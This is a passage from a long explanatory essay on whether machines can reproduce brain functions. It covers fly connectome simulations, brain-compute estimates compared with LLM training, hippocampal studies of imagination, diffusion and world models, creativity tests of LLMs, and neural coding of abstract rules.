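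The model also made predictions that nobody had tested. Researchers had thought that one little-understood group of taste neurons attracted flies to food, but the model predicted that these neurons would discourage feeding. Shiu and colleagues used light to switch on these neurons in living flies, and the flies became less likely to extend the proboscis in response to weak sugar. Strong sugar overcame the effect, as the model had also predicted.

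Another case shows why it helps to simulate a map instead of just reading it. Two groups of touch-sensitive neurons connect directly to a cell involved in grooming, through 103 and 78 synapses. Only one group strongly activated the cell in the simulation, and recordings from flies confirmed this, although the synapse counts alone would suggest that both groups activate it. Based on the model, three inhibitory neurons may cancel the other group's effect, but Shiu and colleagues have yet to test this in a fly.

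Overall, 91% of the model's 164 testable predictions agreed with experiment. This figure makes the model look somewhat better than it is, because many of the predictions came from a test of 106 cell types, of which only 14 made flies extend the proboscis when switched on. Predicting that none of them would do so would have been right 87% of the time. The model was right about 95% of the time, and 10 of the 11 cell types it picked out produced the movement. Its accuracy on the predictions outside this test was 84%, which is still impressive for such a simple model.

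The model's mistakes mostly have known causes. Its neurons are silent until something excites them. In a living fly, many neurons fire all the time, and inhibiting an inhibitory neuron can let the cells it was suppressing fire. The model cannot reproduce this, which probably explains why it failed to predict that one inhibitory cell type triggers feeding. It was also wrong about a cell type that seems to rely on neuropeptides.

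Another 2024 study, by Janne Lappalainen and colleagues, combined a wiring diagram with knowledge of what the circuit does. They built an artificial network whose connections followed those in the fly's visual system, then trained it to detect motion. Training set the values missing from the wiring diagram, such as the strengths of connections between types of cell. The activity of many cells in the trained network matched other researchers' recordings from flies. Shiu and colleagues note that this approach needs a clearly defined task and can involve hundreds of adjustable values, 734 in one example.

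Researchers can easily name a task for the fly's motion circuits, but not for the human hippocampus. With a wiring diagram of the hippocampus, they could try training a model of it on general tasks, such as predicting what a person will see next, but they could not be sure that the circuit had evolved to perform them.

Simulations can also be much larger than the available maps. In 2025, researchers from Japan and the Allen Institute in Seattle presented a simulation of an entire mouse cortex, with about 9 million neurons and 26 billion synapses, run on the Japanese supercomputer Fugaku. Nobody has mapped the wiring of a whole mouse cortex, so they filled in the connections from more general data about cell types and the links between regions. The simulation shows that computers can run detailed models of this size. It does not by itself show that the model behaves like a mouse's cortex,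 which depends on how well its activity matches recordings from mice.

None of these models meets the definition of brain emulation. The fly model of Shiu and colleagues does not learn, get hungry or control a body, and it reproduces only a few simple responses well. Connecting it to a simulated body would let it move, but much of the realism could then come from the body rather than the brain model. To claim an emulation, researchers would have to show that the simulated brain selects the same actions as a living fly in situations they had not used to build or adjust it.

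### A processor with a complete map

Unlike the worm's map, the map of the microprocessor that Jonas and Kording studied was almost everything a builder needed. For a brain, someone would also have to measure what the different kinds of neuron do.

The same map was much less useful for understanding the chip. Jonas and Kording write that an engineering student would say the processor reads an instruction from memory, decodes it, and then either changes a number in its internal storage or communicates with the outside. To add two numbers, it sends them to an arithmetic unit, whose smaller circuits each add one pair of binary digits. Jonas and Kording wanted to know whether the methods of neuroscience would produce this description.

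One method, applied to part of the chip, grouped transistors by how they were connected, much as neuroscientists use wiring to sort neurons into types. It produced several types, although physically there is only one. The groups reflected real differences, since some contained transistors that store information and others contained ones that reverse a signal. But the grouping did not show how the processor carried out instructions.

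Jonas and Kording also averaged the activity in small areas of the chip, as brain researchers do with electrodes and scanners. The averages showed rhythms rather like brain waves. Some researchers treat such rhythms in the brain as clues to how its regions communicate, but the chip's rhythms were by-products of its calculations. A method for working out which areas influence one another found some links but missed others, including an obvious one between the unit that accumulates results and the chip's internal storage.

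Reducing the activity of all the transistors to six underlying patterns produced some that matched the chip's clock and the signal that switches the chip between reading and writing memory. Both are important parts of how the chip works, but someone who did not already understand computers would have had trouble recognising them or seeing why they mattered.

The test was arguably unfair to neuroscience. Jonas and Kording recorded the chip only while it started up three games, and they admit that simpler tasks would have made the results easier to interpret. If the processor had repeated a single addition, for example, disabling transistors might have revealed the adding circuit. Neuroscientists also design experiments to test particular theories, while this study mostly applied standard analyses to see what emerged. Brains may have more specialised regions than the chip, which would make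 some of the methods work better on them.

Even so, the study shows that failing to explain a system does not necessarily mean its principles are too deep for engineers to reproduce. The methods failed on a chip whose principles students learn in a few lectures. Neuroscientists' failure to explain abstract thought may likewise reflect the limits of their methods more than any special difficulty in abstract thought itself. The brain may also be much harder to explain than the chip, and the study does not settle which explanation is right.

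Jonas and Kording mention a practical standard by which we understand part of a system if we can describe its inputs and outputs accurately enough to replace it with a synthetic part. Some engineers are trying to do this for sensory and memory systems in the brain. By this standard, building a functional replacement for a brain region would count as understanding it, but the builders would first need to know what the region's outputs should be.

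### How much detail matters

The claim that one neuron is as complex as an artificial network of five to eight layers comes from a 2021 study by David Beniaguev, Idan Segev and Michael London. They started with a detailed computer model of a large neuron from a rat's cortex and trained artificial networks to predict, millisecond by millisecond, when it would fire. When they removed the model neuron's NMDA receptors, which let nearby inputs on a dendrite strengthen one another, a network with a single hidden layer was enough. Much of the extra complexity therefore came from one known mechanism.

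The finding shows that replacing each cortical neuron with a single artificial unit would lose a lot of what the neuron does. It is often used to argue that artificial networks are far too simple to match a brain. But it doesn't establish that thinking depends on everything that would be lost, because a network that has to reproduce every spike from a cell must copy the cell's quirks as well as its useful work.

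The fly model is some evidence that a model can leave out much of the brain's detail. It omits the shapes of neurons and treats them all as the same kind of unit, yet it predicts which neurons take part in feeding. But extending a proboscis to feed is a simple response, and fly neurons differ from human ones. Nobody knows whether a model this crude would work for a process such as planning a journey, in which activity has to continue for minutes without any input.

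Srikanth Ramaswamy told Quanta Magazine that engineers need to find a "sweet spot" where added biological detail justifies the extra computing power and energy. For an emulation, the sweet spot depends on which details affect what the particular brain would do. A functional replacement could have a different sweet spot, or could leave out neurons altogether.

#### Estimating the computation

The amount of computation a brain does also depends on how much detail one counts. In a 2020 report for Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation, Joseph Carlsmith estimated how many basic arithmetic operations a computer would need each second to do tasks as well as a human brain. One of his methods multiplies three quantities:

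operations per second = synapses × signals per synapse per second × operations per signal

With 10¹⁴ synapses, one signal every ten seconds and one operation per signal, the estimate is 10¹³ operations per second. With 10¹⁵ synapses, one signal a second and 100 operations per signal, it is 10¹⁷. Carlsmith thought it more likely than not that 10¹⁵ operations per second would be enough, given the right software, but he put a small probability on needing more than 10²¹.

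We can compare these figures with the computation used to train an LLM. Thirty years is about 9.5 × 10⁸ seconds, so a brain that does the equivalent of 10¹⁵ operations a second would do

10¹⁵ × 9.5 × 10⁸ ≈ 10²⁴ operations

by the age of 30. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in computing, estimates that xAI used about 5 × 10²⁶ operations to train Grok 4, an LLM released in July 2025. That is about 500 times as many. If the brain does 10¹⁷ operations a second, the 30-year total rises to about 10²⁶ and Grok 4's training used only five times as many. At 10²¹ a second, the person would be ahead by a factor of about 2,000.

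If the lower estimates of the brain's computation are right, training Grok 4 took more computation than a person uses in growing up, yet it still could not do everything that people can. More computation therefore does not guarantee general ability. But the comparison does not show why Grok 4 fell short. Its learning method may have been worse than the brain's, its data may have been unsuitable, or the brain may do more computation than these estimates suggest.

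It also leaves out the evolution that made brains good at learning. Leo Kozachkov, a neuroscientist then at IBM, raised the same problem with comparisons of energy use, where researchers disagree about whether to count evolution as part of the brain's training. The Grok 4 figure leaves out engineers' past experiments too, though that is surely a much smaller omission. A developer can also train a model once and run many copies of it, whereas every person has to learn separately.

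None of these sums is an estimate of the computing power needed to emulate a human brain. Fugaku can perform more than 10¹⁷ operations a second, the top of Carlsmith's range for this method, but the mouse simulation that ran on it had only about one ten-thousandth as many neurons as a human brain. The simulated neurons were far more detailed than Carlsmith's method assumes. If a machine must reproduce such detail, human-level AI would probably need much larger computers. If it only has to match the brain's results, the need for computing power is a weak reason to expect a long wait, unless the brain's requirements turn out to be near the top of the estimates.

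## How the brain imagines, and what machines do instead

Doctors have known since the 1950s that people who lose the hippocampus on both sides of the brain can no longer form lasting memories of events. Many of these patients also have trouble imagining events that never happened. Much of the causal evidence about how the brain imagines comes from studying these patients.

### Imagining with a damaged hippocampus

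H.M., the best-known patient, had tissue removed from both temporal lobes, including much of the hippocampus, to treat his epilepsy. When asked in 1992 what he would do the next day, he replied "whatever is beneficial" (Mullally and Maguire, 2014, *Memory, Imagination, and Predicting the Future*). His case could not show that the hippocampal damage was responsible for this answer, because he had lost neighbouring tissue too.

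*Patients with hippocampal amnesia cannot imagine new experiences* (Hassabis, Kumaran and colleagues, 2007) compared five men whose brain damage seemed confined to the hippocampus with ten healthy men of similar age, education and IQ. (Demis Hassabis later co-founded DeepMind.) Each man heard ten short cues, such as lying on a beach in a tropical bay, and for each one described a new scene in as much detail as he could without using a memory. The patients' descriptions averaged 27.5 on a richness scale from 0 to 60, and the healthy men's averaged 45.1.

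The patients' scenes were also fragmented. After imagining each scene, the men chose from 12 statements the ones that fitted it. Eight statements described a connected scene and four described fragments. Hassabis and colleagues converted the choices into a score from −6 (most fragmented) to +6 (most connected). The healthy men averaged 3.7 and the patients 0.1, although both groups rated their scenes as about equally vivid.

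The patients had a reminder card and did not repeat themselves, so forgetting the task does not seem to explain the result. A lack of sensory details to draw on does not seem to explain it either, because one patient tried more scenes with relevant photographs, sounds and smells and did no better. The scoring is a weaker point because the main scorer knew which men had brain damage, and a second scorer who did not know checked the descriptions of only two men.

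One of the five, P01, imagined scenes as well as the healthy men did, although he had lost nearly half the volume of each hippocampus and could remember almost nothing of his own life. In *Imagining fictitious and future experiences*, Maguire, Vargha-Khadem and Hassabis (2010) gave the same test to Jon, a 28-year-old who was born very prematurely and whose hippocampi were about half the normal size. Jon also did as well as the healthy men, while P03, a patient of similar age and IQ from the original group, did very badly.

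| | Richness (0 to 60) | Spatial coherence (−6 to +6) |
|---|---|---|
| Ten healthy men, average | 45.1 | 3.7 |
| Five patients, average (including P01) | 27.5 | 0.1 |
| P03, one of the five | 20.3 | −1.3 |
| Jon | 42.8 | 3.1 |

P01 said that a scene came to him "in one shot" and that he could move around in it, whereas Jon, who called himself "the complete opposite of a visual person", said he had to start somewhere and fill in the details. Both men scored normally, so one cannot tell from the scores alone how someone arrived at a description.

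Hurley, Maguire and Vargha-Khadem (2011), in *Patient HC with developmental amnesia can construct future scenarios*, raise the same issue about HC, a woman with hippocampal damage from early life. A laboratory in Ontario had found that she was poor at imagining her future. Hurley and colleagues tested her in London and found her normal, even when they applied the Ontario scoring to three of her scenes. The Ontario test used only four cues, each a single word, while most of the London cues were whole sentences. Hurley and colleagues suggest that people like HC succeed by drawing on general knowledge, such as what a harbour usually contains, and may not visualise a scene. If so, HC gets the same results as other people on this test, at least, by a different process, which is functional replacement inside a human brain.

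### The dispute with Squire's group

Larry Squire and his colleagues in San Diego doubt that imagining depends on the hippocampus. For *Role of the hippocampus in remembering the past and imagining the future* (Squire, van der Horst et al., 2010), they tested five patients with hippocampal damage and one with more extensive damage. The five could imagine plausible future events in normal detail. In their review, Mullally and Maguire object that these patients were not really amnesic, because their memory problems were mild and their scores did not differ significantly from the control group's.

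Squire's *Sparing of spatial mental imagery in patients with hippocampal lesions* describes a later attempt to separate imagining from remembering. Six patients did four tasks that required mental images but very little memory, such as mentally folding a flat pattern into a cube or turning a tilted letter upright to see whether it was backwards. They did as well as healthy people on all four. But when asked to remember material from three of the tasks, they scored 60% to 69%, compared with 73% to 83% for the healthy group.

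Each side has an explanation for the other's patients. The four men who did badly in the 2007 study all had limbic encephalitis, which can damage the brain well beyond the hippocampus, whereas P01 had had meningitis. Squire suspects that damage outside the hippocampus may have caused the men's fragmented scenes. Maguire's group suspects that the patients who did well still had some working hippocampus. *Scene Construction in Amnesia* (Mullally, Hassabis and Maguire, 2012) reports a brain scan in which the remains of P01's right hippocampus were active while he imagined scenes. Squire points out that two earlier patients with similar shrinkage were found after death to have lost nearly all their hippocampal neurons. The scan also can't show that P01 needed the active tissue to imagine the scenes.

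The two sets of results conflict less than they seem to. Mentally turning a letter upright is much simpler than inventing a crowded market, and Squire accepts that the hippocampus might be needed for more elaborate images. Maguire's group found that its patients could vividly imagine single objects. So the hippocampus is probably unnecessary for mental images in general, but it remains unclear whether building a whole scene requires it. *Imagination as a fundamental function of the hippocampus*, a 2022 paper, argues more broadly that the hippocampus is where the brain generates imagined content. That claim is hard to accept without a good account of what the surviving tissue was doing in the patients who imagined normally.

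### Building scenes or recombining memories

Maguire and Hassabis developed the scene construction account to explain their patients' impairments. They hold that the hippocampus builds a coherent space, and other brain areas supply the things in it. Damage to the hippocampus should therefore spoil any imagined scene, whether set in the past, the future or no particular time. It should also make people get lost, since finding a route usually involves picturing places, but it should not affect thinking that needs no scene.

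Daniel Schacter and Donna Rose Addis give the other main account in *On the nature of medial temporal lobe contributions to the constructive simulation of future events* (2009). It starts from the finding that imagining the future uses much of the same machinery as remembering the past. They propose that the brain stores past episodes in a form that lets it rearrange the parts. Someone planning a holiday might combine a beach from one trip with a friend from another. People who cannot retrieve past episodes should therefore find it hard to imagine new ones, and damage to the recombining process should impair imagination even when the layout of a scene doesn't matter.

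Mullally and Maguire (2014), in *Counterfactual thinking in patients with amnesia*, tested a kind of imagination that depends less on scenes. Six patients with hippocampal damage and ten healthy people read about Noel, who was in a plane crash with a pilot friend, and then said how the day might have gone differently. Every patient could change one event and tell a new, logical version of what followed. The patients also picked the same kinds of turning point as the healthy group.

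The patients differed from the healthy group in one respect, choosing fewer of the changes to Noel's day that people tended to picture as scenes. Other volunteers had sorted ten possible changes into five that people tended to picture this way and five that they did not. When asked which changes Noel would dwell on, the patients chose an average of 1.5 from the pictorial five, while the healthy group chose 2.7. Both groups chose an average of 3.0 from the less pictorial five. The patients also said that the scenes they imagined while retelling the story were fragmented.

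This result fits scene construction better, because the patients could rearrange events but avoided versions that needed a scene. It is not decisive, though. The story gave the patients the parts to rearrange, while Schacter and Addis's theory is about parts that people retrieve from their own past. Mullally and Maguire could not test that, because their patients remembered too little of their lives to imagine changing them. The tasks were also so easy that both groups scored close to the maximum.

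P01 is a more serious problem for the recombination account because he had almost no remembered episodes to recombine. He may have relied on general knowledge of beaches and pubs, but that would mean rich imagination does not need remembered episodes. The scene construction account can explain his case only if his surviving tissue was enough to construct scenes.

Further evidence comes from a memory error. People who look at a photograph often remember seeing slightly more of the scene than it showed, presumably because they have imagined what lay beyond its edges. In *Shaping the Space*, Blomkvist (2025) describes a study in which patients with hippocampal damage did not make this error. They could name things that might be beyond the edge but could not say where those things would be in relation to the rest of the scene, as scene construction predicts.

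Addis and Schacter (2012), in *The Hippocampus and Imagining the Future*, call it an open question whether imagining the future requires the hippocampus. They note that it may be active in scans because it is either combining details or storing the imagined event for later use. The hippocampus also seems to take part in some abstract inference, so building scenes may be only one use of a more general process.

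### The wider network

*From single scenes to extended scenarios* (Taube, Leelaarporn and colleagues, 2026) examined how the hippocampus works with other brain areas. The researchers scanned 19 people at a resolution of 0.9 millimetres, which is unusually fine for fMRI. For ten seconds at a time, the volunteers imagined an object such as a black espresso, a still scene such as a busy café, or an unfolding scenario such as meeting a friend for coffee. In a fourth condition, they counted the letters in a nonsense word.

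All three kinds of imagery engaged the back of the cortex, the hippocampus and the ventromedial prefrontal cortex, the lower middle part of the front of the brain. The hippocampus contributed mainly to scenes and scenarios. Prefrontal activity was lowest for objects, higher for scenes and highest for scenarios. Taube and colleagues propose that the prefrontal area starts a scenario and passes it to the hippocampus, which builds one scene after another. Earlier studies that timed brain activity from its magnetic fields support this order, since they found that prefrontal activity drove hippocampal activity.

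However, meeting a friend for coffee involves more people, objects and movement than a cup of espresso. The rise in prefrontal activity could therefore reflect how much there was to imagine rather than a special role in linking scenes over time. Studies of patients with damage to the area have had mixed results. One found that they could describe coherent single scenes, and another that they gave fewer details than healthy people.

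These regions belong to the default mode network, where Epp and colleagues found the fMRI signal especially unreliable as a guide to oxygen use. Direct stimulation avoids that problem. In a 2024 study, Eleonora Bartoli and colleagues asked 13 patients with implanted electrodes to think of new uses for everyday objects. Stimulating parts of the network made the suggestions less original but did not reduce their number.

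General disruption is an unlikely explanation, since a confused or distracted patient would probably have produced fewer ideas as well. But the study does not show what the network contributes. Stimulation might have stopped unusual ideas from arising, or it might have made patients worse at noticing which of their ideas were unusual.

### Telling images from reality, and managing without them

Imagining something uses some of the same parts of the visual system as seeing it, so the brain needs a way to tell the two apart. In a 2025 study, Nadine Dijkstra and colleagues asked 26 people to look for a faint pattern in visual noise while imagining a pattern. When the imagined pattern matched the one they were looking for, people with vivid mental images were more likely to report that it was really there, even when the screen showed only noise.

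Activity in the fusiform gyrus, on the underside of the brain, predicted these reports. This activity seemed to combine signals from the eyes and from imagination, and people reported a real pattern when the total was high enough. Suppose the threshold is 10. If a faint pattern contributes 3 and a weak mental image contributes 4, the total is 7 and the person reports nothing. If the image is vivid and contributes 8, the total is 11 and the person reports seeing the pattern. Another area, the anterior insula, was more active when people judged that a pattern was real. The experiment used very simple patterns. With a whole scene, people have many other clues to whether they are imagining it, such as the effort it takes.

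Some people cannot voluntarily form visual images, a condition called aphantasia. Blomkvist notes that their memories and imagined futures contain less detail but do not disappear. She also describes how philosophers distinguish forming an image from imagining that something is the case. A person can suppose that Paris is not the capital of France, and work out what would follow, without picturing anything. When Francis Galton asked people in the nineteenth century to picture their breakfast tables, most of the scientists he first approached told him that mental imagery was unknown to them, though they could presumably still devise experiments. A machine's lack of mental images is therefore a poor reason to say that it cannot imagine.

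*Defining imagination* (Vieten, Eitzen and colleagues, 2026), a review that mentions Galton's survey, drew on 180 articles and found 60 named aspects of imagination. They include hearing a tune in one's head, rehearsing a conversation, daydreaming, blending two concepts and guessing what a friend is thinking. The reviewers conclude that imagination is part of memory, planning and social understanding, not a separate faculty.

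The 60 aspects describe how scholars use the word "imagination" and are not 60 separate mechanisms in the brain. Vieten and colleagues say they did not derive them from test data. But the patients who could revise Noel's day without being able to picture it are good evidence that a person can have at least some of these aspects without others. So nobody should expect neuroscientists to find one mechanism of imagination, or engineers to build one. A machine may match people in some of these abilities and fail in others.

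### What nobody can yet explain

Suppose a designer thinks of a teapot covered in a hedgehog's spines. Her brain has to select hedgehogs from the thousands of things she knows about. It has to combine the two so that the spines are on the teapot, rather than, say, tea being poured over a hedgehog. And it has to judge whether the result is funny, ugly or worth making.

Neuroscientists can name regions that probably take part in each step, but they cannot say what makes the cells that represent hedgehogs become active while the designer is thinking about tea. They have no agreed account of how cells represent a new arrangement of familiar parts, and they know even less about how cells evaluate an idea. Dijkstra and colleagues studied judgements of whether something is real, but the designer already knows that her teapot is imaginary and wants to know whether it is any good.

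Recordings from single cells have begun to show how the brain represents imagined things. In a 2024 study of patients with implanted electrodes, Varun Wadia and colleagues found that about 40% of a group of object-coding neurons in the temporal lobe used the same code when patients imagined objects as when they saw them. Blomkvist cites work in which rats used a brain-machine interface to move through a virtual environment by activating their internal maps of it. Both studies concern recall of familiar things. They show that a brain can activate a representation of something that isn't present, but not how it chooses between representations or builds a new one.

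Premise (1) is right that this gap exists. Someone trying to build a mechanistic replacement for human imagination would not know what to copy at any of the three steps.

### How image generators make new pictures

Engineers did not wait for an answer. Many image generators are diffusion models, which learn to remove noise from pictures. During training, a program mixes each picture with random noise:

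noisy picture = *a* × picture + *b* × noise

As *a* falls towards 0 and *b* rises, the picture disappears. A network learns to estimate the noise in each mixture. To make a new picture, the program starts from pure noise and uses the network to remove the noise a little at a time, while a text prompt guides each step.

Oddly, a network that learned this task perfectly could not make anything new. Its best guess at the clean picture would be a weighted average of its training pictures, with weights that depend on how far each one is from the current noisy picture:

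weight ∝ exp(−distance² / 2*s*²)

Here *s* is the amount of noise that remains. If two training pictures are at squared distances of 4 and 6, their weights are about 73% and 27% when *s*² is 1, so the guess is a blend. When *s*² has fallen to 0.1, the nearer picture outweighs the other by about 22,000 to 1. By the end, the program would have reproduced a picture from its training set.

Real generators make new pictures because they do not learn the task perfectly. Mason Kamb and Surya Ganguli argued in 2024 that convolutional networks fall short because they work on small patches and do not track where in the picture each patch belongs, so they assemble a mosaic of patches from many training pictures. Equations based on this idea closely predicted the pictures that small trained networks produced. The idea may also explain why image generators used to draw hands with too many fingers. Each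 patch looked like part of a hand, but nothing ensured that the patches together formed a correct hand. Large text-to-image systems also use attention, which connects distant parts of a picture, so the theory only partly applies to them.

This is a kind of recombination, and it partly resembles Schacter and Addis's account, in which new scenes are old material rearranged. The extra fingers even resemble the hippocampal patients' scenes, in which the parts were right but did not fit together. The resemblance may go no deeper than that. A person can take a beach from one particular holiday and remember which holiday it was, while a generator's training pictures survive only as small adjustments to millions or billions of weights. The person also usually has a purpose in imagining the beach and can reject the result. A basic diffusion model has no step for evaluating the finished picture, so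 the user does that, or engineers add a second program trained on people's preferences.

### Learned world models

Some systems come closer to imagining for a purpose. A learned world model is a network that predicts how a situation will change after an action:

next situation = *f*(current situation, action)

Michael Stryker doubts that a model of the world will emerge from text, but engineers can also train one directly from video or from a program's own experience. The program can then test actions inside the model before taking them.

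Suppose the program compares two plans. The model predicts that the first will bring a reward of 3 at once and nothing afterwards, and that the second will bring nothing for two steps and then a reward of 10. If each step of delay multiplies a reward by 0.9, the second plan is worth 0.9 × 0.9 × 10 = 8.1 and the first is worth 3, so the program chooses the second without having carried out either.

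Dreamer, a system that Danijar Hafner and colleagues described in *Nature* in 2025, learns in roughly this way. It practises on 15-step sequences that its own world model generates. It was the first program to collect diamonds in the game Minecraft without human examples. A player has to gather materials and make a series of tools before reaching a diamond, so random attempts almost never succeed.

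Dreamer has a working version of all three steps that neuroscientists cannot explain in the brain. One network selects actions, the world model combines them into a sequence of events, and another network estimates how good the outcome is. Its engineers could build these parts because Minecraft has a clear goal. They supplied the rewards, and nobody could write down a similar reward for good ideas in general. The events Dreamer imagines are compressed lists of numbers, not pictures, and they cover only situations in the game it is learning.

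Other world models produce scenes that people can see. Genie 3, which Google DeepMind announced in August 2025, turns a written description into an environment that a user can move through. It kept places consistent for a few minutes, so a building usually looked the same when the user turned back to it. This is a machine version of the spatial coherence that most of the 2007 patients lacked. Genie 3 produces it by predicting each new frame from earlier ones, and has no known equivalent of a hippocampus.

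### Comparing people and models

The largest comparison of creativity so far is by Antoine Bellemare-Pepin and colleagues, published in *Scientific Reports* in January 2026. They compared several LLMs with 100,000 people on the Divergent Association Task, which asks for ten nouns that are as different from one another as possible. A program scores the answers by how rarely the words occur in similar contexts:

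score = 100 × average distance between pairs of words

"Cat" and "dog" are close in meaning, so they lower the score, while "cat" and "treaty" are far apart. GPT-4 scored higher than the average person, but the more creative half of the people scored higher on average than any of the models, and the top tenth scored higher still.

Jennifer Haase, Paul Hanel and Sebastian Pokutta found a similar gap in 2025, when they gave 14 LLMs the same task and the one about new uses for everyday objects. On the second task, every model scored higher on average than the average person, but only 0.28% of the models' answers reached the level of the top 10% of human answers. The researchers also found no improvement in LLMs over the previous 18 to 24 months. The models in both studies are now old, so their scores may not reflect how models perform in late 2026.

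The 0.28% rate is less of a problem for a machine that can answer thousands of times, because a thousand answers would contain about three at that level if the rate held. Someone would still have to find those three. A person with good judgement could use such a machine very productively, but a machine that replaced the person would need that judgement too.

Morgan McCarty and Jorge Morales tested mental imagery in 2025 with a task that psychologists had long thought people could do only by picturing things. For example, people imagine a capital D turned on its side with the curve at the top, and a J underneath it. Most people who picture this see an umbrella. McCarty and Morales wrote dozens of new puzzles like this, so the answers could not have been in the models' training data, and gave them to 100 people and several LLMs in words alone. The best models did significantly better than the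 average person, and better still when allowed to reason for longer.

Either the task never required mental pictures, or the models form internal representations that serve the same purpose. The test can't distinguish between these explanations. If someone with aphantasia solved the umbrella puzzle, psychologists couldn't tell which explanation applied to that person either.

### Whether the tests measure imagination

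All these tests score what someone produces. A critic can fairly say that imagination happens beforehand, and that a list of unrelated nouns is at best a trace of it. Neuroscience News' *Why AI Cannot Replace the Transformative Power of Human Creativity* (2026) reports a related argument about art from Amit Zoran, a computer scientist at the Hebrew University of Jerusalem. He argues that AI lets people make sophisticated works without the years of learning that used to change them. He thinks the value of human creativity lies more in that change than in the finished work.

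Zoran may be right about why people should go on painting, but his argument does not count against functional replacement, because it assumes machines can produce the works. An employer who needs an illustration is paying for the picture, whereas someone who takes up the cello for pleasure would gain nothing from a machine that played it for them.

Psychologists, too, can judge a person's imagination only by what that person produces. Hassabis and colleagues relied largely on their patients' descriptions, and on the statements the men ticked, when they concluded that the men could not imagine new experiences. Hurley and colleagues gave HC a normal score even though they suspected that she had not visualised anything. If her descriptions count as successful however she produced them, it would be inconsistent to reject a machine's descriptions only because it produced them differently.

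A better objection concerns what the scores predict. A test that asks for unrelated nouns is useful for people because those who do well on it also tend to do well on some other creative tasks. We can't assume the same is true of an LLM. It has processed far more text than any person could read, and it may be good at finding unrelated words without being good at anything else people use imagination for.

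So a machine's score on a creativity test is evidence only of how well it does on that test and very similar ones. To find out whether machines can replace the imagination of designers or novelists, researchers would have to test them on the work those people actually do, including choosing what to make and deciding to throw most of it away.

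## How the brain thinks abstractly, and how machines compare

Abstract thought is easier to test than imagination because many abstract problems have right answers. In a matrix puzzle, a person sees a grid of shapes with one missing, works out how the shapes change along the rows and columns, and picks the one that completes the pattern. Psychologists use such puzzles to measure fluid intelligence, the ability to solve new problems with little help from prior knowledge. Neuroscientists know roughly where brain damage lowers people's scores, and they have recorded the activity of single brain cells while people worked out a hidden rule. They still don't know how cells apply a rule to things a person has never encountered.

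### Where reasoning happens

Difficult tasks of many kinds, including mathematics and logic puzzles, activate the same set of frontal and parietal brain regions, which neuroscientists call the multiple-demand system. In *The multiple-demand system but not the language system supports fluid intelligence*, Woolgar, Duncan and colleagues (2018) tested whether reasoning depends on this system by studying 80 people with brain damage. They used brain scans from large numbers of people to estimate how likely each point in the brain is to belong to the multiple-demand system or to the language system, and weighted each patient's damage by that probability. For example, ten cubic centimetres of damage count as six where the probability is 0.6, but as one where it is 0.1.

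Weighted damage to the multiple-demand system predicted how much fluid intelligence a patient had lost, but damage to the language system did not. This was a double dissociation, because the pattern reversed for verbal fluency, which is how quickly people can come up with words.

Older studies are less consistent. *A Meta-Analysis of Relationships between Measures of Wisconsin Card Sorting and Intelligence* cites a study by Daniel Tranel and colleagues that found no link between frontal damage and scores on a matrix test. The frontal lobes are large, so some of those patients may have had damage that missed the multiple-demand regions. *Graph lesion-deficit mapping of fluid intelligence* says that earlier researchers mainly studied veterans with penetrating head wounds, described the damage crudely and often used tests that do not really measure fluid intelligence.

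People with major frontal damage also show goal neglect, in which they understand a rule but do not follow it. A patient might correctly explain that he should press a button whenever a light comes on, then watch the light come on and do nothing. *Task rules, working memory, and fluid intelligence* links this failure to scans in which activity in frontal and parietal regions increased as people received new instructions. In the corresponding parts of monkeys' brains, neurons change what they respond to from one step of a task to the next. Duncan proposes that these regions gather whatever each step requires into a temporary mental program, but this does not explain how their cells do it.

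### Cells that represent a hidden rule

*Abstract representations emerge in human hippocampal neurons during inference* (2024) reports recordings from single neurons in epilepsy patients. Courellis (2025), in *A Study on the Content, Format, and Implementation of Neural Representations*, describes the experiment in detail. Seventeen patients saw four pictures, one at a time, and pressed a left or right button for each. They learned the correct buttons from feedback and earned 5 or 25 cents for each right answer. Every 15 to 32 trials, the correct buttons all switched without warning, as in this example:

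| Picture | Context 1 | Context 2 |
|---|---|---|
| A | left | right |
| B | right | left |
| C | left | right |
| D | right | left |

A patient who has worked out this structure can infer the new answers from one mistake after a switch. If left is now wrong for picture A, then left must be right for picture B, even though B has not appeared since the switch. The researchers sorted 36 sessions by whether the patient beat chance when first able to make this inference, and compared neural activity between the two groups.

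They were looking for what Courellis calls an abstract format, which he defines geometrically. If each neuron's firing rate is a coordinate, the activity of two neurons is a point on a graph. Suppose two neurons fire at these rates:

| Situation | Neuron 1 | Neuron 2 | 3 × neuron 1 + neuron 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Picture A, context 1 | 3 | 2 | 11 |
| Picture A, context 2 | 6 | 3 | 21 |
| Picture B, context 1 | 2 | 5 | 11 |
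| Picture B, context 2 | 5 | 6 | 21 |

The last column is a weighted sum, like the one an artificial neuron computes. Someone who had seen only the rows for picture A could tell the contexts apart with a threshold of 16, and the same threshold would work for picture B. The four points form a square, so changing the context moves the activity the same distance in the same direction for either picture. The context is in an abstract format because a rule for reading it that was learned in some situations also works in new ones. A different sum, 3 × neuron 2 − neuron 1, is 3 for picture A and 13 for picture B in both contexts, so the same cells can represent both the picture and the context without mixing them up.

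If the two rows for picture B swapped places, the cells would carry as much information as before, because every situation would still have its own pattern. But the threshold learned from picture A would give the wrong context for picture B every time. Cells can therefore carry all the relevant information in a form that does not help with new cases.

The patients' hippocampal neurons represented the context in an abstract format only in sessions where the patients made the inference. Even in those sessions, the researchers could no longer detect the context in the hippocampus just before a patient made a mistake. The format did not come from neurons firing more, because hippocampal neurons fired about a third less in the successful sessions than in the others, after the researchers excluded a few unusual sessions.

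Between sessions, the researchers spent a few minutes explaining the hidden structure. Afterwards, five patients who had not made the inference before made it with new pictures, but four others still did not. Instruction produced hippocampal patterns similar in geometry to those patients developed by trial and error.

The effects were modest, though. There are 35 ways to split the eight combinations of picture and context into two equal groups. Averaged across these splits, the researchers could tell the two groups apart from hippocampal activity 57% of the time in unsuccessful sessions and 62% in successful ones, compared with 50% by guessing. They also had to pool neurons from different patients, so the geometry comes from several brains combined.

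The recordings don't show that patients needed the format to make the inference. *Hidden state inference requires abstract contextual representations in the ventral hippocampus* (2024) provides causal evidence from mice, which needed part of the hippocampus to infer an unseen change in a two-option task. But the men with hippocampal damage who struggled to imagine scenes had IQs similar to those of healthy men. The hippocampus may therefore help people discover new hidden structure without being necessary for reasoning in general.

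The frontal lobes may use the same format. In an abstract for the *28th Annual Computational Neuroscience Meeting* (2019), Marcus Benna and colleagues describe it in two frontal areas of monkeys as well as the hippocampus. *The shape of our thoughts*, by the researchers behind the human study, calls the format's restriction to the hippocampus remarkable, because it was absent from the five other areas they recorded. However, they did not record from the parietal lobe or the outer side of the frontal lobe, where much of the multiple-demand system lies.

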